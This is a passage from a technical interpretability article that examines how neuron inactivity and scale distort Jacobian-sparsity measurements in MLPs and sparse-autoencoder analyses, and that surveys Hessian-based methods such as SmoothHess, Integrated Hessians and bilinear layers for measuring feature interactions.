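The second example shows how inactivity can still make the whole MLP's Jacobian look sparse. In this example, the MLP has 10,000 hidden neurons with independent random weights centred on zero, and which neurons are active doesn't depend on those weights. Each entry of J is a sum of many independent terms, so it's approximately normally distributed, with a variance proportional to the number of active neurons. If the share of active neurons falls from 50% to 5%, the variance falls by a factor of 10 and the typical entry shrinks by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

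Suppose a researcher counts the Jacobian entries whose absolute value exceeds a fixed threshold, set to one standard deviation of the entries when 50% of the neurons are on. At that point, 32% of the entries exceed the threshold. When only 5% of the neurons are on, the entries have a smaller standard deviation, so the same threshold equals 3.2 standard deviations and only 0.16% of the entries exceed it. The count falls by a factor of 200, although the weights are unchanged and every input feature still connects to every output.

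### Activation sparsity in trained networks

This matters because training reduces the share of active neurons. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reported that around 50% of ReLU outputs are typically nonzero in a randomly initialized network, and far fewer after training. The drop appeared in transformers for language and images, and to a lesser extent in convolutional networks. According to a summary in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), skipping the inactive neurons in the language model T5 would save about 90% of the computation in the MLPs' second matrix, which implies that only about a tenth of the neurons are active for a typical token.

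In the random-weights example, a drop in activity from 50% to 10% would reduce the share of entries above the threshold from 32% to 2.5%. Training also changes the weights, which could increase or offset the second drop. But trained and random ReLU networks already differ greatly in activity, and this difference may be unrelated to which features are connected.

Peng and colleagues also define derivative sparsity, which counts the neurons whose activation function has a nonzero slope. For a ReLU, this equals activation sparsity, because the output is nonzero exactly when the slope is. The two can differ for other functions. With ReLU(z) + 1, for example, every neuron has a nonzero output, but the slopes, and therefore J, are the same as for an ordinary ReLU. For a network without ReLUs, one should therefore count nonzero slopes rather than nonzero outputs when estimating how inactivity affects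 the Jacobian.

Derivative sparsity, however, describes the diagonal of D, not the entries of W₂ D W₁. No published work seems to measure how much of a ReLU network's Jacobian sparsity comes from inactive neurons. For the map to the hidden neurons, the formula implies that nearly all of it does when the weights are dense. For the whole MLP, the formula shows only that inactive neurons could have a large effect on threshold counts.

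The share of inactive neurons also depends on the layer and on how many tokens are considered together. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, compared sparsity on single tokens with sparsity over whole sequences and batches. In small transformers, the first and last layers had distinctive and in many ways opposite patterns. Wild and Anderson also studied neurons that turn off during training, and found evidence that training dynamics, rather than chance or outliers, are the main cause. A neuron that never turns on makes the same row of D W₁ zero on every input, unlike the neurons in the four-neuron example.

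### Kolmogorov–Arnold geometry

The most detailed measurements of zero rows come from papers that had a different purpose and drew on the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem. The theorem states that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. In its proof, a fixed inner map sends n inputs to at least 2n + 1 hidden coordinates. At almost every point, most of these coordinates are locally constant, so most rows of the inner map's Jacobian are zero. Which rows are zero varies from point to point. With two inputs and five coordinates, at least three rows are zero at almost every point.

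Freedman and Mulligan (2025), in *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, tested whether ordinary training produces similar Jacobians. They trained networks with three inputs and one hidden layer of up to 32 neurons to fit a product of sines that acts as a smooth version of XOR, a linear function, or random numbers. Their Jacobian covers only the map from the inputs to the hidden neurons.

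Freedman and Mulligan's networks use GELU, whose slope isn't exactly zero over a whole range of inputs as ReLU's is. They therefore counted a row as zero if its average absolute slope was below a threshold that very few rows fall below before training. A row could be near zero because the neuron's weights are small, which affects every input, or because its activation function is nearly flat at the current input. At the batch size used for the main experiments, they found no appreciable number of rows near zero on 99% of inputs. They concluded that essentially all the near-zero rows came from flat activation functions. In a ReLU network, the equivalent pattern would be activation sparsity.

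The percentages they published are for groups of three neurons, not for single rows. For each group, they took the determinant of the neurons' 3 × 3 matrix of slopes, which is one of the Jacobian's minors. Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026), in *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, write such a minor as

(product of the three activation slopes) × (determinant of the three neurons' weights)

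A minor is near zero if any of its three neurons has a slope near zero, so inactivity affects minors more strongly than single entries. With a cutoff that would label about 0.3% of minors as zero by chance, 4.8% counted as zero in the 32-neuron XOR networks, compared with 0.36% for the linear target and 0.47% for random numbers.

Freedman and Mulligan also used a measure that doesn't depend on the overall size of the slopes. They divided the sum of the absolute values (the L1 norm) by the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm). The square of this ratio has a simple meaning as an effective number of entries:

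effective number = (Σ |Jₖᵢ|)² / Σ Jₖᵢ²

If n entries are equally large and the rest are zero, the effective number is n. The values in the table are approximate because they are squares of published averages for networks with 32 neurons.

| Network | Effective number of slopes, out of 96 | Effective number of 3 × 3 minors, out of 4,960 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 743 |
| Trained on a linear function | 40 | 709 |
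| Trained on random numbers | 32 | 440 |
| Trained on smooth XOR | 37 | 264 |

Training on XOR barely changed the effective number of slopes but clearly changed the minors, in which activation slopes are multiplied in threes. These results are therefore good evidence for input-dependent inactivity, but not for sparser connections between single inputs and single neurons. The networks trained on random numbers had the lowest effective number of slopes, although they learned almost nothing, with an R² of 0.02. So a concentrated Jacobian does not by itself show that a network has learned useful structure.

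Vanherreweghe, Freedman and Adams (2025) found similar patterns in a larger study of handwritten digit images, *Scale-Agnostic Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Neural Networks*. They trained GELU networks with two hidden layers of 64, 128 or 256 neurons and computed the Jacobian from the 784 pixels to each hidden layer. Trained networks had more concentrated Jacobians than random ones, especially in the first layer and for 2 × 2 minors. The patterns were stronger in larger networks, although all three sizes reached about 98% accuracy.

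The Jacobian for the second hidden layer has the form D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁, where D₁ and D₂ hold the activation slopes of the two layers. Flat neurons in the second layer make whole rows of the Jacobian small, while flat neurons in the first layer only remove terms from the sums that form its entries, as in an MLP with a linear output. The weaker pattern in the second layer can't be used to separate these two effects.

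The published ratios are not all directly comparable. Vanherreweghe and colleagues divide L2 by L1, so a higher value means more concentration, whereas for Freedman and Mulligan a lower value does. Fernández and colleagues note that the maximum L1/L2 ratio increases with the size of the network. With three inputs, the maximum is 3.5 for four neurons and 9.8 for 32, so a ratio of 3.4 would mean almost no concentration in the small network and a great deal in the large one. They propose a family of measures that range from 0 to 1 whatever the size of the network, with 0 meaning that all minors are equally large and 1 that only one is nonzero.

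### Trained and re-initialized Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues compared Jacobians in trained and random language models to check their Jacobian SAEs (JSAEs). If JSAEs find computations that a model has learned, they should work much better on a trained model than on the same model with random weights. Automated interpretability scores for ordinary SAEs fail this check, because earlier work found that they were roughly equal for trained and random models.

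Farnik and colleagues trained both JSAEs and ordinary SAEs on trained and re-initialized versions of two Pythia models, and counted the slopes above several thresholds over 10 million tokens. The trained models had fewer large slopes with both kinds of SAE. The relative improvement from ordinary SAEs to JSAEs was also much larger in the trained models. They concluded that Jacobian sparsity is at least partly connected to structure that language models learn.

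Inactive latents can't explain the difference, because TopK keeps the same number of latents active in both models, but inactive hidden neurons could. Pythia uses the GELU, so inactive neurons rarely have a slope of exactly zero, but the slope is small when a neuron's input is well below zero (−0.09 at an input of −2 and −0.01 at −3). If the inputs to the neurons are spread symmetrically around zero, as one would expect with random weights and no biases, the average slope is exactly 0.5. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* reported that these inputs are strongly biased towards negative values in a trained GELU network. If the same is true of Pythia, training would make many of the slopes in the middle of the product smaller. Farnik and colleagues' comparison doesn't control for this.

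A reader of the paper raised a simpler objection. If training only multiplied the MLP's output by a small constant, fewer slopes would exceed a fixed threshold, but the connections would be no sparser. The reader suggested a measure that doesn't depend on scale, such as the ratio of the L1 and L2 norms.

This objection also applies to the larger relative improvement in trained models. Suppose the slopes are normally distributed, and that in both models JSAEs halve every slope without making the distribution sparser. The models differ only in that the trained one starts with slopes half as large.

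| Model | Share above the threshold with ordinary SAEs | Share with JSAEs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-initialized (threshold at 1 standard deviation) | 32% | 4.6% | 7 times |
| Trained (threshold at 2 standard deviations) | 4.6% | 0.006% | about 700 times |

The reduction looks a hundred times larger in the trained model, even though JSAEs had the same effect on both. The example uses invented numbers, and real slopes are not normally distributed, but it shows that a ratio of threshold counts still depends on scale.

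Farnik agreed with much of the objection and said the comparison with random models wasn't a central claim of the paper. The team had considered dividing the slopes by their L2 norm, but decided against it because this norm depends too much on the many small slopes and not enough on the few largest. Farnik thought the L4 norm (the fourth root of the sum of fourth powers) or the largest slope would be more promising.

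The concern about the L2 norm has some basis. In a made-up Jacobian with 10 slopes of 1 and 1,014 slopes of 0.05, the small slopes account for 20% of the sum of squares but only 0.06% of the sum of fourth powers. But dividing by any of these norms would remove the effect of a uniform change in scale, so the reply justifies choosing a different norm but not using raw counts.

Farnik and colleagues computed several norms, but they used them to compare JSAEs with ordinary SAEs, not trained models with random ones. Their evidence that the Jacobian penalty produces real sparsity in a trained model is therefore stronger than their evidence that trained models have sparser Jacobians than random ones. The second claim may well be true, but smaller slopes or less active neurons could also explain the published counts.

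### Controls for scale and inactivity

The simplest control is to report the effective number of slopes next to the threshold count. The table shows both for three made-up MLPs with 10,000 neurons and random weights. In the last MLP, only 5% of feature pairs are connected, and their slopes are as large as those in the first MLP. The effective share is the effective number divided by the number of entries.

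| MLP | Neurons on | Pairs with a connection | Slopes above the threshold | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, half active | 50% | 100% | 32% | 64% |
| Dense, mostly inactive | 5% | 100% | 0.16% | 64% |
| Sparse connections | 50% | 5% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

By the threshold count, the mostly inactive MLP is ten times sparser than the one with sparse connections. The effective share is the same for the two dense MLPs, as it should be, but it still depends somewhat on inactivity. If only one neuron were on, the effective share of the dense MLP would fall from 64% to 41%, because every slope would be a product of two random weights instead of a sum of many such products.

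Any measure computed over the whole matrix also depends on the relative scale of the features, as the same reader pointed out. For example, a 10 × 10 Jacobian in which every slope is 1 has an effective number of 100. Scaling up one output feature's activations by a factor of 100 scales its row equally and reduces the effective number to about 12. Computing the effective number separately for each output feature avoids this, because it remains 10 for every row. To correct for the scale of the input features, one can multiply each slope by the input feature's typical activation. Doubling the activation halves the slope, so the product stays the same.

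A second control is to match the activation rates. Within one network, a researcher can restrict the comparison to tokens that activate the same number of neurons. To compare a trained network with a random one, they can lower the random network's biases until each layer has the same share of active neurons as in the trained network, and then train the SAEs. Wild and Anderson's results are a reason to match the rates layer by layer. GELU neurons aren't simply on or off, so in a GELU network it's better to match the whole distribution of activation slopes. Lowering the biases also changes the size of the MLP's output, so this control still needs a measure that doesn't depend on scale.

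Shuffling the gates tests whether it matters which neurons are on, and not only how many. Keep the weights and the active latents for a token, randomly reassign the diagonal entries of D to different neurons, and recompute

W_enc W₂ D W₁ W_dec

If the shuffled Jacobians are as sparse as the real one, the sparsity must come from the number of active neurons, the weights or the choice of latents, rather than from which neurons are active. If the real Jacobian is sparser, the neurons that are on together have more selective connections than a random set of the same size. One can also use D from another token, which preserves how often each neuron is on, or replace D with the identity matrix, which gives the Jacobian with every neuron on. All three tests need only matrix products and no retraining.

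The last control is to pool connections over inputs, counting a pair as unconnected only if its slope is near zero on every input where both features are active. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, show how much this can change the result. They computed exact Jacobians for eight simulated robot tasks. Each entry is the slope of one part of the next state with respect to one part of the current state. In four tasks, no entry was zero on every sampled step, while in the other four, between 5% and 19% of entries were. Many more entries were zero on only some steps. For example, in a task where a robotic finger spins an object, the Jacobian was sparser when the finger wasn't touching the object.

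These temporary zeros are accurate. While the finger is clear of the object, small movements do not affect the object. Similarly, a neuron in a language model that is inactive on a token contributes nothing to the output on that token. A sparse Jacobian may therefore correctly describe the computation on one input, but it does not imply that the network as a whole has few connections, or that the same few connections would explain the next input.

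Pandaram and colleagues also trained MLPs to predict the robots' next states. Training made the networks' Jacobians sparser, but they remained far less sparse than the simulator's. An L1 penalty on the slopes increased sparsity but made the predictions worse. Part of the gap may come from the ELU activation function, whose slope for a negative input z is eᶻ. This slope falls below the paper's threshold of one in a million only when z is below about −14, so a neuron could rarely produce a near-zero slope by being inactive.

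Pooling needs a lot of data. A neuron that is active on one token in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never being active in a random sample of 10,000 tokens. Any connection that runs only through that neuron would then look absent. Most pairs of latents are active together on very few tokens, which makes the problem worse.

The weights give a limit that needs no data. A ReLU's slope is never more than 1, so for every possible input

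|Jₖᵢ| ≤ Σⱼ |(W₂)ₖⱼ| |(W₁)ⱼᵢ|

where the sum now covers all the neurons. For SAE latents, W_enc W₂ replaces W₂ and W₁ W_dec replaces W₁. In a GELU network, the limit is about 13% higher, because the GELU's slope reaches 1.13. If the limit is below the threshold, the connection is negligible on every input. If it's above, the connection may still be negligible, because the neurons that would add up to a large slope may never be on together. In the four-neuron example, the limit is 10 for each input, but the largest slope that occurs is 4.

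Training a network to have mostly zero weights makes many of these limits exactly zero. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* recommends this as a simple way to be sure that connections are sparse, but warns that such models are very expensive to train.

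## Measuring second-order effects with the Hessian

The mixed second derivative measures how the slope for one feature changes with another, which a Jacobian does not show. All the second derivatives of one output form its Hessian, a square matrix with the mixed ones off the diagonal. A Hessian across a single MLP is fairly easy to compute but harder to interpret, because a second derivative, like a slope, describes the function only near one point, and in a plain ReLU network it is zero wherever it exists.

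### The Hessian of a standard MLP

For the active latents on a token, let A = W_enc W₂ hold the weights from the hidden neurons to the output latents, and let C = W₁ W_dec hold the weights from the input latents to the neurons. The closed form for the Jacobian is then

Jₖᵢ = Σⱼ Aₖⱼ φ′(zⱼ) Cⱼᵢ

A small rise in another input latent, m, changes the input to neuron j by Cⱼₘ times as much, and therefore changes that neuron's slope by φ″(zⱼ) Cⱼₘ times as much. The mixed second derivative is

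∂Jₖᵢ/∂sₘ = Σⱼ Aₖⱼ φ″(zⱼ) Cⱼᵢ Cⱼₘ

Each neuron contributes the product of its output weight, its curvature, and its weights from the two input latents. A skip connection contributes nothing because it is linear. As with the Jacobian, the formula assumes that TopK keeps selecting the same latents.

Farnik and colleagues use 32 active latents on each side. This gives 496 pairs of input latents for each of the 32 output latents, or 15,872 mixed derivatives per token, compared with 1,024 slopes. The mixed derivatives take less computation than their number suggests. In an MLP with 1,024 inputs and outputs and 4,096 neurons, computing A and C takes about 268 million multiplications. The slopes then take about 4 million more, and the mixed derivatives about 65 million.

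The mixed derivatives can correct a prediction that fails for large joint changes. In the earlier example with 32 latents at 2.5 and a coefficient of 0.01 on every pair, the slopes predicted a drop of 70 from removing all the latents, but the true drop was 39. Each of the 496 pairs adds a second-order term of 0.01 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 0.0625. These terms sum to 31, which equals the error exactly because the function has no terms beyond second order.

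For a GELU neuron, the curvature is φ″(z) = (2 − z²) n(z), where n is the standard normal density. It is 0.80 at z = 0, falls to zero at about ±1.41, and is slightly negative beyond that (−0.11 at ±2). Neurons whose inputs are close to zero therefore usually contribute most.

Farnik and colleagues found almost no curvature when they varied one latent at a time, which measures only the diagonal of the Hessian. The mixed derivatives could still be large. A small diagonal would rule this out, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if Aₖⱼ φ″(zⱼ) had the same sign for every neuron j, but output weights come in both signs.

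### Hessian-vector products

The rest of the network has no such short formula, and a full Hessian grows with the square of the number of features. Computing a Hessian-vector product, Hv, avoids building the matrix. Hv is the rate at which the whole gradient changes as the features move in the direction v. Automatic differentiation computes Hv by differentiating the gradient once more, in that direction only.

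The choice of v determines what the product Hv measures. If v changes only latent i, the result contains the mixed derivatives of i with every other latent. If v is a planned change δ to many features, the scalar ½ δᵀHδ gives the full second-order correction to the first-order prediction.

Zhang and Wang's proposed correction to attribution patching is of this second kind and needs only one additional backward pass. They also tested a version that takes several steps along the patch and found it at least as accurate as integrated gradients, with much less compute. Since most components don't need correcting, they recommend screening all of them with attribution patching, flagging the estimates that look unreliable, and correcting only those. The correction accounts for curvature along one component's patch, so it improves that component's score but doesn't show which other components interact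 with that component.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for a pair. Suppose two connections enter the same component, and patching them changes the component's input by Δm₁ and Δm₂. Their interaction in the task score is approximately

Δm₁ᵀ Q Δm₂

where Q is the Hessian of the score with respect to that input. One Hessian-vector product gives QΔm₂, and a dot product with any other incoming change then gives the interaction between the two. The error of this approximation grows with the cube of the size of the changes, so it may fail for a full ablation.

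### ReLU networks have no curvature except at the kinks

A ReLU neuron's slope is constant on each side of its threshold, so φ″ is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Because every term in the Hessian formula contains φ″, the Hessian is zero at almost every input, however strongly the features interact.

Averaging Hessians over nearby inputs doesn't help. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi et al., 2023) points out that random samples almost never land exactly on a kink, so their Hessians are zero and the average is too.

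A common remedy is to replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

A larger β sharpens the bend, bringing the curve closer to a ReLU. The table applies this curve to the AND unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs on. The on/off interaction is the four-point difference of the outputs at the corners of the unit square.

| Sharpness β | Mixed second derivative at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 1) | On/off interaction |
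|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.974 | 0.227 |
| 3 | 0.447 | 0.567 | 0.437 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| 30 | 0.00001 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At β = 1, the second derivative is clearly positive, but the smoothed unit's output is almost twice the original's. At β = 10, the output is nearly right, but the second derivative has shrunk to 0.066 because the curved region is narrower and the input now lies mostly outside it. Neither value is the "true" second derivative, so anyone reporting a softplus result should always state β and check that the smoothed network's outputs are still similar to the original's.

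Torop and colleagues smooth the function as a whole instead of each neuron. Their method, SmoothHess, takes the average output over Gaussian noise around the input and computes the Hessian of that average. It needs only gradients of the original network:

H ≈ average of Σ⁻¹ δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ

where δ is a random perturbation and Σ is its covariance matrix. If raising feature 1 tends to raise the slope for feature 2, the two are correlated across samples, and the corresponding entry of H is positive. A ReLU's slope does change between samples on opposite sides of its threshold, so the method detects the kink without landing on it.

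The result still depends on the amount of smoothing. For the AND unit at (1, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each input gives a mixed derivative of 0.44, and reducing it to 0.1 gives 0.005. But the standard deviation is easier to interpret than β, because it sets how far from the input the measurement reaches.

Torop and colleagues compared the two kinds of smoothing by training a six-layer ReLU network on a function equal to Kx₁x₂, where K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. The average interaction around the origin is 2.5. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 for every noise variance above roughly 0.003. As β varied, the softplus Hessian passed through 2.5 only briefly, at a β somewhere between 100 and about 3,000.

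They also used each method to predict a network's output at random points near an image. The table gives mean squared errors within a distance of 1 for a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, for the score of the predicted class and for a neuron in the penultimate layer.

| Prediction based on | Class score | Internal neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 5.0 | 0.014 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.49 | 0.00083 |
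| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 0.25 | 0.00070 |
| Smoothed gradient and SmoothHess | 0.12 | 0.00016 |

SmoothHess with the smoothed gradient had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and distance. For the class score shown here, smoothing the gradient reduced the error tenfold, while adding the Hessian reduced it only a further fourfold. Someone who wants better predictions of large changes could therefore start by averaging the gradient over nearby inputs.

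The input features in these tests were pixels, and SmoothHess takes a lot of compute on them because an ImageNet image has around 10 billion feature pairs. With 32 active latents, the Hessian would be only 32 by 32, but the Gaussian noise would need some adapting because it can make latents negative.

### From a local derivative to an on/off interaction

Adding up the mixed derivative over the whole range of both features removes the dependence on a single point. For any smooth function of two features,

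∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ f₁₂(x₁, x₂) dx₁ dx₂ = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The right-hand side is the on/off interaction. Integrating f₁₂ over x₂ gives the slope in x₁ when x₂ is on minus the slope when x₂ is off. Integrating that difference over x₁ gives the combination of four outputs on the right-hand side.

The same steps work for the ReLU version of the AND unit if we start from the difference in slopes. When x₂ is on, the neuron switches on once x₁ passes 0.5, so the average slope for x₁ is 0.5. When x₂ is off, the neuron never switches on, so the average slope is 0. The difference is 0.5, which matches the value computed from the four outputs. All the curvature that the Hessian misses lies on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, which passes through the square.

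A compromise that needs less computation is to make a large change in one feature, by removing latent m, and compare the gradient for the other latents before and after. In the AND unit, removing x₂ lowers the slope for x₁ from 1 to 0, so the comparison detects the interaction without smoothing. One additional gradient per latent covers that latent's pairs with all the others. This resembles Deep Feature Interaction Maps, a method for DNA sequences that measures how changing one feature alters the attribution of another. Because the slopes are still local, the comparison can miss a threshold that only a large change in the second feature would cross.

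### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, take a different route to a finite interaction. The integrated gradient of feature i is itself a function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients to it a second time. The result is the part of feature i's attribution that depends on feature j:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αα′ fᵢⱼ(b + αα′(x − b)) dα dα′

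Here b is the baseline and fᵢⱼ is the mixed second derivative. Both α and α′ run from 0 to 1, and their product sets the position on the straight line from the baseline to the input. The diagonal value Γᵢᵢ, which Janizek and colleagues call the main effect, is feature i's integrated gradient minus the sum of its interactions with other features.

They show that these values have several useful properties:

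- All the values, diagonal ones included, add up to f(x) − f(b).
- If a feature interacts with no other, its main effect equals its integrated gradient.
- Γᵢⱼ equals Γⱼᵢ for functions with continuous second derivatives.
- The values for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate values.
- Two networks that compute the same function get the same values, whatever their weights.

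The Hessian at a single input lacks the first of these, which makes the size of its entries hard to interpret.

Integrated Hessians contain a double integral, but they integrate only along the diagonal line from the baseline to the input, not over the unit square. The table shows the difference for the small functions used earlier, at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0).

| Function | On/off interaction | Γ₁₂ | Main effect of each input |
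|---|---|---|---|
| AND unit | 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.142 |
| OR unit | −1 | −0.173 | 0.673 |
| Gate x₁x₂ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Integrated Hessians give the interactions the correct signs, so they distinguish AND from OR, whereas integrated gradients could not tell the AND gate, the OR unit and a plain average apart. But Γ₁₂ is only 17% to 25% of the on/off interaction, even though including Γ₂₁ doubles the interaction's share of the total. The name "main effect" is also misleading, because each input to the AND gate receives a main effect of 0.25 even though neither has any effect on its own.

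Evaluating the Hessian only along the diagonal can also miss an interaction altogether. In the made-up unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.2), x₂ blocks x₁. When both are on, removing x₂ raises the output from 0 to 0.8. Along the diagonal, x₁ and x₂ are equal, so the ReLU's input is always −0.2 and the unit stays off. Integrated Hessians therefore assign 0 to the pair, while the on/off interaction is −0.8. Replacing the ReLU with softplus at β = 10 gives −0.26, but only because the bend is wide enough to reach the diagonal.

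Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus in trained networks, without retraining. For a one-layer network, they prove that the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows at most with β² and with the number of features. A larger β makes softplus sharper and closer to ReLU, but can require many more points. In practice, they usually needed fewer than 300 points, and often about 50.

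Their XOR example shows that Integrated Hessians can detect an interaction that the Hessian at the input misses. The network's output is high when exactly one of two features is on. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give the same attributions when both features are off as when both are on. Integrated Hessians find a negative interaction when both are on. The Hessian at the input is zero in every case because the trained function is flat at every data point.

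For a larger test, they trained a network on simulated data with 10 features and 20 pairwise interactions. They then removed interactions in the order each method ranked them, retrained, and recorded how quickly the error rose. They tested five types of interaction: products, maxima, minima, and the tanh and cosine of sums. According to the text, Integrated Hessians beat every existing method on all five, but the caption for the tanh results notes one exception, a sampled version of the Shapley Interaction Index, which measures interactions by switching features on and off. That index was much slower, and would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 1,000 samples with 500 features. Integrated Hessians were slower than other methods when there were few features, so speed is a weaker argument for using them with 32 latents.

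Integrated Hessians assigned a positive interaction to "not" and "bad" in "this movie was not bad" when applied to DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews. A simpler network that got this review wrong mostly showed negative interactions. Several negative adjectives in one sentence interacted positively, because each additional one matters less once the review is clearly negative. In a model of cancer drug combinations, the method detected a negative interaction between two drugs that external data confirmed.

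These experiments all concern interactions between inputs. The formula could also be applied to SAE latents, but with a baseline of zeros, Γᵢⱼ is 0 whenever either latent is inactive. Γᵢⱼ could then split up the effects of active latents, but could not show what an inactive one would have changed had it been active.

### Gated MLPs

A gated unit multiplies φ(g) by u, where both g and u are weighted sums of the features. Let feature i have weight aᵢ in g and bᵢ in u. By the product rule, the unit's slope for feature i is

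φ′(g) aᵢ u + φ(g) bᵢ

Differentiating again with respect to feature m gives

φ″(g) aᵢaₘ u + φ′(g) (aᵢbₘ + aₘbᵢ)

The term with φ″ comes from the curvature of the activation function, and the term with φ′ comes from the product. For the whole MLP, the result is the sum of this expression over all neurons, with each neuron's term multiplied by its weight to the output latent.

When a Swish gate is wide open, its curvature almost vanishes, but a feature in the gate still interacts with a feature in u at full strength. At g = 5, for example, φ″ is −0.02 and φ′ is 1.03. Even with a ReLU as φ, the product term remains whenever the gate is open, so the Hessian of a ReLU-gated MLP is generally not zero. However, it still doesn't capture what happens when the gate opens or closes.

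### Bilinear layers

If φ is the identity, φ″ is 0 and φ′ is 1, so the mixed derivative reduces to aᵢbₘ + aₘbᵢ, which doesn't depend on the input. A single table computed from the weights therefore describes every pairwise interaction at every input, with no need for smoothing, a baseline or sampling.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers of this kind, in which the hidden units are (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). For any output direction, the weights combine into a symmetric matrix Q such that the output is

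xᵀQx = Σ Qᵢₘ xᵢxₘ, summed over all i and m

The Hessian of that output is 2Q. Stacking the matrices for all outputs gives a three-way tensor with one output index and two input indices. To write it in terms of SAE latents, Pearce and colleagues multiply the tensor by one SAE's encoder along the output index and by another SAE's decoder along both input indices. Each output latent is then exactly a weighted sum of products of input latents, followed only by the output SAE's threshold.

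They also split each Q into eigenvectors v with eigenvalues λ, which turns the output into a sum of squares:

xᵀQx = Σ λ (v · x)²

The eigenvectors of the Hessian are directions that have no second-order interactions with each other, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction. If a few eigenvalues dominate, a few directions describe most of the output's curvature. For example, the Hessian of the product x₁x₂ has eigenvalues 1 and −1, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

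This pattern appeared in a negation circuit that Pearce and colleagues found in a six-layer bilinear language model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output latent is active on words like "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. Its strongest interactions pair latents for negation with latents that predict negative words. Neither kind has much effect alone, so the circuit resembles an AND gate. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, as one would expect for a product. Using only the two corresponding directions gives a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's activation, or 0.76 on the tokens where the latent is active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it shows that the method can find a conjunction but doesn't show that most latents are this simple.

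A broader test covered latents in three bilinear language models with up to 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a latent's activation, and for most latents two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75. These figures include only tokens on which the latent was active, and they depend heavily on the SAE. In one model, training the SAE 16 times longer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error barely changed. A low correlation may therefore be due more to an undertrained SAE than to the MLP.

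Pearce and colleagues checked their analysis against a known answer by training a bilinear network to label handwritten digits by whether they resembled either a particular image of a 1 or its negative. They found one large eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed the required similarity. A square suits this task because (v · x)² is large whether the image x matches v or its opposite. The network needed biases to learn a proper threshold, and biases also add linear terms to the output, which a purely quadratic layer cannot represent.

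#### What bilinear layers cost

Pearce and colleagues compared activation functions in a six-layer language model with about 30 million parameters. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated MLPs that use ReLU and Swish, respectively, as the activation function φ.

| Comparison | Bilinear loss | ReGLU loss | SwiGLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

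SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data, but this advantage nearly disappeared when the two models were compared at equal training time. A faster implementation of the gated layers could restore it.

An existing model can also be made bilinear. Swish becomes linear when the parameter that controls its curvature is zero. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered this parameter in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens, then trained the model on 280 million more. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the original activation function and received the same additional training. They tried only one schedule, so a better one might reduce the gap. However, the tensor describes the converted model, which may combine features differently from the original.

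Most language models still aren't bilinear. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that the nonlinear activation function in the usual gated MLPs rules out an exact tensor of this kind. It treats training from scratch as necessary for a bilinear MLP, although the TinyLlama experiment suggests that converting an existing model is at least possible.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the approach to attention. It replaces the softmax with the product of two linear attention patterns and describes the resulting transformers as comparable to standard ones on language tasks. Each pattern multiplies queries by keys, so two patterns and a value multiply five copies of the input. The layer is therefore a polynomial of degree 5, whose second derivatives again vary with the input. Degrees also multiply across layers, so even without attention, six bilinear MLPs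 in a row can produce a polynomial of degree 64. The full tensor for a deep model can be too large to build, so the paper stores it as a tree of smaller tensors, one for each layer.

### Few measurements between internal features

Apart from bilinear models, there seem to be no published measurements of the mixed derivatives between SAE latents across a language model's MLP. The closest work differs in the features, the output or the method:

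- Zhang and Wang use second derivatives inside language models, but from a component to the final score.
- *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis, applies the Hessian and Integrated Hessians to a model's inputs.
- *PolySAE* (2026) adds products of two and three latents to an SAE's decoder. One product, of latents for "coffee" and "star", corresponds to contexts about Starbucks. These terms describe how latents combine to represent an activation, not how an MLP computes with them.
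- Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure interactions between SAE features by switching subsets of them on and off, without using a Hessian.

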